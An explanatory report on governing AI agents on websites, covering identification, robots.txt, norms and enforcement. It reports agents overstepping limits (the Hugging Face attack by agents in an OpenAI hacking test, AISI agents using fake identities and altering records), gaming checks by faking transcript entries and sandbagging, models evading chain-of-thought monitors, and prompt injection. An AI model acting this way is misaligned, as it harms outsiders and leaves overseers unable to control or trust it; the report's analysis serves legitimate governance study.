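# Governing Autonomous AI Agents in Shared Online Spaces

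## Agents, the people behind them and the spaces they enter

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on outside systems, with limited human supervision. An agent asked to plan a trip may search for flights, compare hotels, fill in a booking form and pay, choosing most of those steps itself. Agents now browse, buy, post, write code and negotiate on websites that many people and other agents use at the same time. Website operators and other users usually cannot see an agent's instructions or tell whom it works for. Governing agents there means deciding which rules apply to them, how others can find out who sent them, and what happens when they break a rule.

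Software has acted on the internet without a person operating it for decades. According to *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), the range of things the software might do has changed. An ad-buying platform or a trading bot works towards a fixed objective with moves that its programmers wrote in advance, so an observer could mostly list its possible failures at the design stage. An agent built on a large language model (the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) takes a loosely worded request, breaks it into smaller tasks, picks its tools and revises the plan when a step fails, so nobody can list beforehand everything it may try. The boundary is blurry in practice, since some products sold as agents follow steps that programmers set in advance.

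### Who stands behind an agent

The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The operator is the firm or person that runs the agent, and the developer is the firm that built the underlying AI model. A shared space is any online place open to many parties, such as a shop, a forum, a code repository or a social network. Its host is whoever runs it and can admit, restrict or exclude those who use it.

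The principal gives an instruction to the agent, which carries it into a shared space where it meets other people and their agents. The operator keeps the agent running, and the developer provides the model that does the agent's reasoning. The host runs the shared space. Of these parties, the host deals directly only with the agent, so it can learn about the principal, the operator or the developer only through the agent's connection or some separate arrangement.

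One party often fills several of these roles. When a subscriber sends OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent to an online shop, the subscriber is the principal and OpenAI is both operator and developer. Someone who runs the open-source agent Browser Use on a laptop with an Anthropic model is both principal and operator, and Anthropic is only the developer. There may also be no human principal. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) consider the possibility of AI systems without one, running on poorly monitored computers.

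Lawyers also use the word "agent", for someone who has authority to act for a principal and may bind that principal by doing so. Tang and Saadé warn against confusing the two senses, and calling software an agent does not give it this legal power. Both senses involve delegation, a principal's grant of limited authority. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) describes the human as the principal and the software as the actor that exercises delegated authority. Knowing that a login is genuine is then no longer enough, and a host may also want to know which agent is acting, for whom, with permission to do what, and for how long.

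### How an agent reaches a site

How much of this a host can find out depends heavily on the way the agent comes in.

Some hosts have a **machine interface**, usually called an API (application programming interface), that lets other programs send them commands without using web pages or buttons. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a newer standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. DataDome's *AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) describes MCP traffic as now measurable. DataDome sells protection against bots, which are programs that visit websites automatically.

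A program that uses such an interface typically presents a key or token issued by the host. This lets the host see which registered client is calling, and often for which account. The host also defines the form of each command it receives, such as searching for an event, reserving a seat or paying. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on property and AI agents, stresses that the host designs, limits and monitors this channel. An agent cannot open an account through the interface, for example, if the host provides no command for doing so.

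**A browser in the operator's cloud.** Where no suitable interface exists, an agent can use the same pages as a person. ChatGPT Agent and Meta's Muse do this by clicking and typing in a browser on a remote machine, so the host usually sees a visitor with a data centre's network address. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that 99.3% of Muse's requests in a sample DataDome examined came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure.

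Scripts on the page can read further details of the visitor's computer. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven agents on a test website and found that ChatGPT Agent's browser always reported one font, Calibri, and 13 processor cores, regardless of which operating system it reported. This combination is very unlike what an ordinary customer's computer would report.

A cloud agent's traffic does not always come from a recognisable data centre, though. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, had six agents visit their own test sites. A reputation service classed 88% of ChatGPT Agent's IP addresses as hosting infrastructure. The share was 2% or less for the standard cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern, because both connected through residential proxies, which route traffic through household internet connections.

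Some agents work in the user's own browser. Claude for Chrome is an extension added to the user's existing browser, while ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are browsers with an agent built in. If the user has signed in to a shop, the agent acts inside that account, with access to its purchase history and any saved payment card. *Delegation Rights* calls such agents account-level proxies and says their authority comes entirely from the user's.

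To the host, this looks like a known customer coming back. The local agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested used the same network as the human testers, and the reputation service flagged none of their addresses. Wang and colleagues ran Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use on the same Mac and found that all three produced the same browser fingerprint, which was essentially the laptop's own. A browser fingerprint is the bundle of details, such as screen size and fonts, that a site can collect. The agents still typed and scrolled differently from people, but a host can detect this only if it records that behaviour.

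Even a machine interface, the most informative of these channels, does not show the host what the user asked for. The host receives a clean record of commands, but only the user and the operator have the conversation that produced them.

### robots.txt and the user-agent string

Websites already had a way to manage automated visitors before agents arrived. It was designed for crawlers, which are programs that go from page to page copying what they find. The most familiar ones serve search engines. A site's owner can place a text file called robots.txt at the site's root, with rules for particular bots. For example, the owner can ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay out of the entire site by writing "User-agent: GPTBot" followed by "Disallow: /". A bot sends a short text called the user-agent string with every request, which names the program. The host can check this name against its rules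 and can also set its server to refuse requests from certain names.

Robots.txt works only if programs choose to read and obey it. Srinivasan (2026) points out in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* that compliance has been voluntary for the thirty years the file has existed. Fayolle and colleagues put a robots.txt file on a test site and tried three common scraping tools. Only scrapy stopped, because it obeys the file by default, while cURL and wget never requested it.

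The user-agent string doesn't reliably identify the sender either, since whoever writes the program can put any name in it. DataDome's *Businesses struggle to identify AI agent traffic* counted 16.4 million requests falsely labeled as Meta's crawler and 7.9 million falsely labeled as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User.

OpenAI and Google publish the network addresses that their bots use, so a host can check whether a bot claiming one of their names is an impostor. Some operators have also begun to sign their requests cryptographically, which makes a claimed name harder to forge. Neither method identifies an agent that gives no name and presents itself as ordinary Chrome, which is what Amazon accuses Perplexity's Comet of doing in a lawsuit.

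Even when operators identify their bots, sites may not be able to control all of them through robots.txt. OpenAI runs GPTBot to collect training data, OAI-SearchBot to build its search results, and ChatGPT-User to open pages when a user's question requires it. It lets sites manage GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot through robots.txt, but states that for ChatGPT-User "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a person initiated the visit. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI's earlier documentation applied robots.txt to all three.

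Google makes the same distinction. Its ordinary crawlers always follow the file, while its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore it. Those fetchers include Google-Agent, Google's name since March 2026 for agents running on its own infrastructure. Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity applies similar reasoning to its user-triggered fetcher, whereas Anthropic says that all three of its bots follow the file. TollBit, a company that tracks AI visits for publishers, counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator's reasons.

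A "Disallow" rule in robots.txt is an instruction to a training crawler, but it may be only a request to an agent acting for a user, depending on the operator. In September 2026, only about 13% of 668,523 sampled websites had rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Cloudflare, an infrastructure company with more than 20% of the web behind its network, announced in 2026 that over half of internet traffic was non-human. It sells bot management and is building ways to charge agents for access, so it gains when site owners worry about bots. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by its employees Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, presents the figure as a milestone for "agent traffic", a label it applies much too broadly.

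The headline figure counts requests for web pages, and bots made 60.5% of those by August, according to The Stack's *AI is taking over the internet*. It leaves out streaming, apps and email, and people still account for most of the time spent online. Most of the bot traffic came from bots unrelated to AI. In 2025 these already made half of all page requests on Cloudflare's network, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025*, while AI bots averaged 4.2%, according to VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data*. Fastly, another network company, has put bots at 29% of web traffic. Each company sees only its own customers' sites, and telling bots from people involves some guesswork. Avani Wildani, formerly Cloudflare's head of AI research, called it "a constant struggle" in an interview with Ma and Wong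 (2026), in *Bots outnumber humans online*.

Crawlers account for far more AI traffic than agents do. DataDome, which sells bot protection, recorded nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests from July to September 2026, up 41.5% on the previous quarter, but its category includes crawlers, and almost half the requests came from two Meta bots that collect and index pages. Agentic browsers, which click and type on a user's behalf, made 58.2 million requests in September, or about 0.7% of the quarter's monthly average of some 8.3 billion. In 2025 data from HUMAN Security, another seller of bot protection, agents performing browser tasks made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*.

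Published growth rates for agent traffic are very high because they start from such a small base. HUMAN reported a rise of 7,851% in a year, and Hadfield and colleagues cite a Cloudflare figure of more than 1,700%. Agent traffic also fluctuates. Akamai, which also sells bot protection, saw agent activity fall in nearly every industry after the shopping season of late 2025. Agentic-browser traffic on DataDome's network almost quintupled between August and September 2026, and Muse, which became fully available only on 22 September, supplied a third of the September total. Comet's traffic fell by 65% between July and September.

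Fewer user counts are available. Wang and colleagues list 6 million users for Claude for Chrome and 2.4 million paying users for Comet, but do not show how often these users let the agent act.

Where agents send their requests matters more for governance than how many they send. In DataDome's sample, 8.9% of Muse's requests reached pages for logging in, paying, creating accounts, filling carts or submitting forms. An agent on those pages can make commitments in somebody's name, whereas a crawler that misbehaves copies text or overloads a server.

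### Four concert tickets

Suppose a user asks an agent for four concert tickets, but the ticket site allows only two per person. The agent buys two through the user's account, runs into the limit, then opens a second account without asking the user and buys two more. The user had not mentioned a limit.

It is unclear which rule applied. "Two per person" could apply to buyers, accounts or the people who will sit in the seats, so four friends going together might think they were well within the limit. The site's terms of service, which the user accepted years ago and the agent never opened, may also forbid duplicate accounts or any automated purchases.

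It is also not obvious who broke the rule. The user asked for four tickets and received them. The agent took the forbidden step, but it owns nothing and cannot pay a fine. Its operator let it create accounts without approval, and the developer trained a model that works around obstacles.

Who could have noticed the agent registering two accounts depends on how it reached the site. If it used a machine interface, both registrations would carry the same client's key. If it used a cloud browser, the site would see two accounts at a data-centre address that the operator's other customers may share. If it used the user's own browser, the site would see two accounts from one household, as it would for a couple living together. The operator may have a log of every step. The user could also have watched the screen, though an agent is meant to make that unnecessary.

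The site can then cancel two tickets or all four, close the user's account, or block all of that operator's agents, including those used by customers who did nothing wrong. If it does nothing, two people further down the queue miss out on tickets.

A norm is a rule or shared expectation about what an agent may, must or must not do, such as the limit of two tickets. Identification means labeling an agent, its operator or its principal, which would let the site connect the second account with the first. Visibility is information about who uses agents, where, how and why. Enforcement means detecting when someone breaks a norm and imposing a consequence.

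## What makes an agent's behaviour hard for others to predict or interpret

The ticket site in the last example would have an easier job if it could predict what an agent would do or tell why it had acted. People often call agents opaque, a word that covers four separate difficulties.

An agent is unpredictable to its developer when even the firm that built the model, knowing the agent's instructions, cannot predict what the agent will do. Suppose a shopping agent nearly always buys the first suitable item on a page, and the developer never tested for this. The habit would surprise the developer, but not a shop that has served the agent a few thousand times. The agent hides nothing, and it records in its notes that it bought the first item because that item met the request.

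An agent is unpredictable to outsiders when they lack information that somebody else has. A user might tell an agent to buy a train ticket as soon as the fare drops below £40. The user knows what the agent will do, and the developer could work it out from the instruction. The railway company sees a visitor who checks the same fare every ten minutes and then buys a ticket. Testing would have shown the developer how the agent shops, but it would not help the railway company, which needs to see the instruction.

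An agent is uninterpretable when people can't establish why it acts as it does, even if they can predict what it will do. For example, an agent that picks the same hotel chain for every trip is easy to predict, but the cause might be the price, the wording of the chain's web pages or something in the model's training data. The agent's own explanation may not match the real cause.

Concealment means the agent, or someone using it, hides or falsifies what the agent did. For example, a ticket reseller might run agents under invented names whenever a popular concert goes on sale. The site's operators expect this and know the motive is profit, but they can't tell which buyers are the reseller's agents.

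### Where the unpredictability comes from

Users tend to state goals loosely. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) borrows the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. This leaves the agent to decide which sales tactics it may use, whether it may hand work to other agents, and when it should check with the user. A more exact instruction would narrow these choices, but the user would then be doing some of the work meant for the agent.

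Behaviour also depends on context, because a language model works out each step from all the text in front of it, including its instructions, its earlier steps and the web pages it has just opened. The same agent with the same request can therefore act differently on two sites, or on one site after somebody edits a product description. Some people plant text on a page to redirect any agent that reads it, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the flagship model the company released in September withstood 99.79% of such attacks in internal tests, up from 96.23%. OpenAI's own automated attacker produced the attacks, so other people's attacks may succeed more or less often.

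An agent that behaves predictably alone may become unpredictable among other agents. When two agents reply to each other, each one's output becomes part of the other's context, so testing them separately won't show where the exchange leads. Speed leaves people less time between the first odd step and its consequences, though it doesn't make any single step harder to predict. Interaction and speed both played a large part in a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

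### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared software repository, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and whose team spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

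METR judged that these agents were mainly looking for information about how OpenAI scored the test, whereas a security team that finds an intruder would normally suspect theft or spying. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to compute the flags, so they could already hand in correct answers. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and their notes show that they expected a scorer to go through their transcripts (the records of each agent's steps) and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They searched Hugging Face for clues about this scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had computed.

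The investigators could reconstruct this because they had the agents' chains of thought, the working notes that a reasoning model writes before it acts. They had an AI model label the reasons in the notes of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Interest in the scorer appeared in the notes of 97 agents and was the main reason for about 60. For roughly 30 others, the main aim was to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail, and it believes the two aims often overlapped.

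The breach was fairly easy to interpret afterwards, at least for people who could read the notes, but it was harder to forecast. One of the investigators titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Some elements of it had appeared earlier. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, and on 4 July heavy traffic from agents had knocked out the shared repository. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy and restarted its tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board running the next day. Someone who put those facts together might have expected another message board, but predicting an attack on an unrelated company would have been much bolder.

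The agents' behaviour depended heavily on what the others were doing. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, and over 90% of them joined in. Agents often wrote in their notes that the attack was outside their task. One explained that it was continuing because the task was impossible and there were "peers doing it". Another announced a risky step on the board, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead.

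About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked entries, which showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The fakes that METR found were small trials. In their notes, the agents described them as a way to fool the automated scorer and very rarely mentioned hiding from people.

The investigators cannot rule out subtler fakes. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, to read some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. The model made errors that took the investigators some time to catch, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it noted every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

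### The AISI runs

Later the same month, agents being tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also acted against outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a security challenge. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

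In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no harm from any of the 19 actions.

Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This is not a general rate of misbehaviour, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The runs were also not independent, since some agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

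The conditions were also unusual. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking. In several runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to solve within its limits, though some agents overstepped those limits even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. Nobody had told the agents to leave outside people alone. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

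It is unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary use. The public normally gets these models with the filters on, and METR thinks such filters would likely have blocked many of the steps in the Hugging Face attack. People also rarely ask a shopping agent to hack into a system, and AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. But agents still need internet access to book or buy things, and a filter designed to detect hacking is unlikely to flag an agent that opens a second account on a ticket site.

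The institute could roughly explain the agents' behaviour as an attempt to finish the task, but it is still unsure whether they treated the maintainer as a real person or as part of the exercise. The answer would affect the remedy, because an agent that mistakes a live site for a test needs better information about where it is, but that information would not help with an agent that deceives people it knows are real.

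### Written reasoning as evidence

Investigators know about the agents' aims in the Hugging Face breach mostly from the agents' chains of thought. The agents faked some records of their commands but showed little interest in altering their reasoning. Earlier research by OpenAI suggested that they might have failed if they had tried, because reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought even when researchers told them these were being monitored.

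Newer models seem to be better at evading monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought (60.9%, against 16.1% for Sol, on a measure reported by Forkast) and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. In tests, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage that the testers had requested.

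Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. It shows that Astra can do so, but provides little evidence of how often it would without the instruction. Astra did better than Sol in other respects, receiving about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is only partly reassuring, because if the flags depend partly on the chain of thought, a model that writes down less incriminating material will also receive fewer flags. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

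Astra uses looped Transformers, which let the model pass data through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried more about the precedent than about Astra. They feared other companies would take the design further, until models reasoned in steps that no human could read.

The host of a shared space never sees an agent's chain of thought, so it depends on the operator or developer to read the reasoning and step in. OpenAI, for example, says it now monitors all outside use of Astra in which the model works with tools. If the chain of thought becomes less reliable, the operator or developer will catch fewer problems and find it harder to explain an incident afterwards.

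### Whether the usual remedies still work

Employers and clients have always handed work to people whose minds they cannot read. They manage with pay, supervision and the threat of penalties. Kolt argues that these may fail for AI agents, on four grounds:

1. Incentives work on someone with interests of their own. An AI agent does not value a bonus by default, and programming it to value its own money would create a conflict of interest with its user.
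2. AI agents often cause harm because they are incompetent at a task, and incentives do not cure incompetence.
3. Monitoring requires somebody who can follow and judge what the agent does. This becomes very costly with agents that act at great speed, in large numbers and in unintuitive ways, and constant human supervision would defeat the purpose of using them. AI monitors could keep up, but they have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch.
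4. Enforcement requires a penalty that deters. Fines, prison and disgrace do not deter an agent with no stake in money, freedom or reputation. Shutting an agent down may be expensive, and some agents might resist it.

Kolt concludes that governing agents will take new technical and legal infrastructure, including better visibility and rules on who is liable for harm.

One reply is that people and firms are opaque too, and society governs them largely by results. A food inspector who finds a filthy kitchen can close the restaurant without learning why it is dirty. Courts often fine companies, even though companies, like AI agents, cannot be imprisoned. Kolt accepts part of this reply, noting that complete monitoring of human agents is rarely possible and that corporations raise a similar problem for punishment.

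People can often respond to an agent's behaviour without understanding its aims. The open-source maintainer in the AISI case did not need to know what the agent wanted, or even that it was an agent, to reject bad code. A ticket site can likewise cancel surplus tickets. Not knowing an agent's aims is a bigger problem when someone has to decide what to protect next. Most people can guess what a human burglar wants, but hardly anyone would have guessed that 700 intruders were looking for details of a scoring check that did not exist.

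The premise about incentives is true of the agents themselves, but it matters less than it seems because somebody runs them. OpenAI and AISI both have reputations to protect, and both tightened their controls after July. Kolt cites other scholars who make a similar point about the producers of AI systems, and his own liability proposals target people and firms. The premise about penalties is limited in the same way, because a fine that won't deter an agent may well deter its operator.

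In July, the agents pursued their operator's goal by means the operator had not allowed. Those at OpenAI often wrote that the attack was out of bounds before joining it. The agents were skilled and had no money at stake, so neither better training in the task nor better pay would obviously fix this problem.

Speed makes agents hard to govern by results, since results arrive after the harm. A refund can make up for a lost ticket, but private data can't be recovered once an intruder has copied it. Still, the AISI case suggests that slow detection can matter more than fast agents. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and staff noticed it on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. AISI now plans to monitor its evaluations live and restrict internet access in advance. Speed is therefore a good reason to set limits that apply before an agent acts, but a weaker reason to give up on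 monitoring.

The premise about numbers holds up best. A large firm also has thousands of employees, but they differ from one another, and some object or go to the authorities. When METR searched its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, it found between three and six, and none went through with it. Copies of one model also share its flaws, so the same failure can occur in hundreds of places at once, though a developer may be able to correct them all with one update, which no employer can do with staff. Checking so many agents takes other AI systems, as Kolt expected. The METR team could not have done its work in the time available without its AI analysts, whose output it still does not fully trust.

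Governing by results also requires some outside knowledge of the party being governed. In *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Kolt described an index of 67 agents that he had helped compile. Fewer than 20% of their developers had disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% had reported an external safety evaluation. Those figures date from April 2025 and may have improved since. Even so, the host of a shared space often doesn't know who owns an agent. A ticket site that finds two new accounts at a data-centre address can cancel the tickets but may not know whom to fine.

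## Norms an agent can follow

A host that can't find the person behind an agent would much prefer an agent that follows the rules unprompted. A norm doesn't have to be a law or a written rule, but habit alone doesn't create one. For example, if most customers of a ticket site buy in the evening, nobody minds an agent that buys at noon. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) makes the usual distinction that a convention can last simply because it helps people coordinate, while a norm also has social pressure or the threat of a sanction behind it.

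### Four kinds of norm

An agent can easily look up laws, but applying them is often hard. In the United States, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 forbids bypassing a technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce a posted purchase limit. To comply, an agent must determine whether American law covers the sale and whether opening a second account counts as bypassing a control, which a lawyer might be unsure about.

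A host's written policy, such as a shop's terms of service, applies only on that host's site, and the host can change it at any time. An agent can find the policy by opening the right page before it starts. It must then work out how clauses written for people apply to software, and put them ahead of the user's request where the two conflict. In April 2026, contributors to OpenStreetMap, a free online map, discussed careless AI-written code submissions. Norman (2026), in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, pointed out that an AI policy addresses humans, unlike instructions for agents. He doubted that the least careful contributors would read any such document.

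A machine-readable rule, such as robots.txt or a quantity limit built into an API, has a fixed format that a program can check without interpreting prose. The agent learns of the rule by fetching a file or receiving an error message, and ordinary software can check each step before the agent takes it. But the host can only ask for things that a program can check. Norman considered treating code submissions more strictly if they failed the project's automated tests, but found from the data that most AI submissions passed. The complaint was that contributors had made no effort, which the tests could not measure.

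Unwritten social expectations cover much of what is left. People queue, split bills and lower their voices in public without a rulebook, and offenders meet with disapproval, get a worse reputation or find that others refuse to deal with them. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of norms among language-model agents, describes explicit rules as precise but rigid, and social norms as covering more situations and adapting as people interact. An agent can learn widespread expectations from its training data, but to follow local ones it has to watch what people on the site do and what they object to, then judge whether its own case is similar.

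### The ticket limit as an agent meets it

People may disagree about how a limit of two tickets per person applies to a group of friends, but hardly anyone would defend opening a second account to get past it. The seller wants to spread the tickets around, and the second account clearly defeats that purpose.

The agent has the wording of the per-person ticket limit, a request for four tickets and a set of web pages. The quantity menu stops at two, but the registration page accepts a new email address. The wording doesn't define who counts as a person or how to count someone who sends several agents. A current language model could probably explain the purpose of the limit if asked. But nobody asks in the middle of a task, and the agent may work around the limit as it would a broken button.

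The site could publish a machine-readable limit of two tickets per account. This would remove the ambiguity, but it would also allow the agent to buy two more tickets through a second account. A limit of two per principal would be closer to what the seller wants, but it works only if agents declare their principals and the site can check the claim. Meanwhile, an unsure agent can buy two tickets and ask the user about the other two, though the user may lose those seats while the agent waits.

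### Regimentation and enforcement

Computer scientists were designing rules for software agents long before language models. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen gave an overview in 2006 of normative multi-agent systems, in which programs represent obligations, permissions and prohibitions explicitly and each agent can decide whether to follow them. A designer can secure a norm by regimentation, which means building the system so that violations are impossible, or by enforcement, which means responding to violations after they occur.

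Esteva and colleagues (2001) developed a formal model of electronic institutions, which combine both methods. The designer specifies the roles agents can take, the conversations open to each role and the obligations that follow from what an agent does. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) explains that software between the agents then admits them and applies sanctions. The standard example in this research is a fish auction. If a buyer bids before the auctioneer opens the round, the software can discard the bid, which makes bidding out of turn impossible. A buyer who wins and then doesn't pay has broken an obligation, and the institution needs a penalty for that.

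Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) took their rules from human communities that share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom had studied shared resources that lasted for generations and found common features in how people ran them, including clear limits on who may use the resource, a say for users in changing the rules, monitoring, and sanctions that start small and grow. Pitt and colleagues wrote such principles as logical axioms that a program can execute. With graduated sanctions, for example, the program records each case of overuse and checks the agent's history before choosing a response. A ticket site could easily copy this by cancelling surplus tickets the first time and suspending the account the second time. Giving users a say in the rules would be harder to copy, because a ticket site's customers normally have no vote.

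Ghoroghi uses an imaginary office building to show how a designer might choose between blocking an action and penalising it. On a hot afternoon, an electricity grid's agent asks the building to cut its demand. The building's agent proposes less cooling, but a checking program predicts up to 28.5°C on the top floors, above the fixed limit of 28°C, and blocks the command. The agent revises its plan, and the program accepts it 47 seconds after the grid's request. Carbon limits are instead checked in a later audit, with sanctions for persistent offenders. Ghoroghi would block an action when the harm is immediate, falls on people who can't renegotiate and is quick to check. The carbon from a single afternoon is small, and the forecast is too uncertain to justify a block.

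The ticket limit can also work either way. Suppose 5,000 people buy tickets, and 50 of them, or their agents, use a second account to buy two extra. The site could regiment the limit by checking every buyer's identity and refusing a third ticket. If each check takes a minute, the checks take about 83 hours of customers' time, and nearly all of those customers would have kept to the limit anyway. The site must also store identity data that somebody could steal. If the check wrongly rejects one honest buyer in 200, about 25 people go without tickets. A disabled customer who needs an extra seat for a carer can't buy one unless the designers allowed for this.

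Under enforcement, buying stays quick and the site checks for duplicate accounts before it sends the tickets. Suppose its detector catches 80% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 40 offenders and about 50 honest buyers, so staff have about 90 orders to review, and the ten offenders it misses keep 20 extra tickets. Cancellation alone is a poor deterrent, because offenders who get caught lose only what the rule already forbade. If the two extra tickets would bring a £100 profit, an 80% chance of cancellation still leaves an expected gain of £20. The site would need to add a penalty of more than £25 to make the attempt unprofitable on average.

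Regimentation takes more work as the number of customers grows, while the work of enforcement depends more on how many people cheat and how often the detector is wrong. Cancelling a ticket before the concert undoes most of the harm, so enforcement seems reasonable when cheating is rare. It becomes much less attractive if agents can open thousands of accounts. Ghoroghi adds that a sanction works only if the agent values something the institution controls, whereas refusing a command works whatever the agent values. Refusing commands partly answers Kolt's worry about penalties, but only for rules that software can check.

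### Wikipedia's bot policy

English Wikipedia governs automated editors mostly through approval and enforcement. Under the May 2024 version of its bot policy, an operator files a public request that states precisely what the bot will do. The Bot Approvals Group, a body of experienced volunteers, typically authorises a short, monitored trial before deciding, and the operator can appeal against a refusal. An approved bot edits from its own account, usually with "Bot" at the end of the name. Its user page identifies the operator, who must answer complaints and repair any damage. The bot should not make more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval, and a completely new task usually needs a new request. Administrators can block a bot that runs without approval or outside its terms.

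The policy suits programs with narrow, repetitive jobs, but an agent that chooses its own articles can't state its task precisely in advance. The policy also generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling and grammar. Writing a whole article is much further outside what the policy allows.

In March 2026, Wikipedia editors had to deal with an agent that had skipped the process. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes the account of that name, which ran on Anthropic's Claude model and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. It edited pages and created several articles, mostly about AI safety and forecasting. When volunteers flagged the writing as AI-generated, the account admitted that an AI agent controlled it and promised on its user page to take responsibility for its content. But Wikipedia's policy makes the agent's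 operator responsible, and no operator had come forward.

An editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features. The agent fell silent, and another editor blocked the account. Days later, the agent answered a question on its talk page and named its supposed operator. Somebody posted the string again, but it had no effect. The agent's code history suggested that the operator had changed the code in the meantime. The agent then accused an editor of harassment, citing Wikipedia's own conduct rules, and lost access to its talk page too. Gizmodo reports that the agent acknowledged on its blog that it had been editing at scale without approval, and that it called the block "Fair".

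Wikipedia's rules therefore worked as enforcement, but the approval stage was never used. Editors also disagreed about whether the existing rules covered such agents. Some pointed to a clause on "bot-like editing", which treats disruptive high-speed editing the same whether a person or a program does it. Others replied that an agent can cause the same trouble while editing at a human pace.

Wikipedia's editors tightened their rules on AI text later that month. The earlier guideline had only prohibited generating new articles from scratch. According to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, the new one lets editors use language models to suggest refinements to their own writing, provided a human reviews the result and the model adds no content. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's cofounder, later told AFP (*Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder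 says*) that agents might be useful for alerting editors to niche news but were not trustworthy enough to edit directly.

In October, the Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) described a case that fits the approval system even less well. The foundation, which hosts Wikipedia and its sister projects, found edits that it believes came from OpenAI's agents. Almost all were tests in sandbox areas, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, possibly to make it fetch data from other sites. Nobody had sought approval. English Wikipedia allows a very small number of sandbox tests without approval, so some of the edits might have been acceptable there, but the changes to the tool's settings would not have been.

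The foundation also attributes millions of page and data requests to the agents, and believes this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May. The bot policy depends on operators knowing where their agents are going and applying for approval in advance, which they can't do for edits they never planned.

### What agents do among themselves on Moltbook

Some researchers have asked whether agents might develop and uphold norms of their own. Much of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that it had over two million registered agents within weeks. People set these agents up and can tell them what to post, so the site doesn't show how agents behave without human influence.

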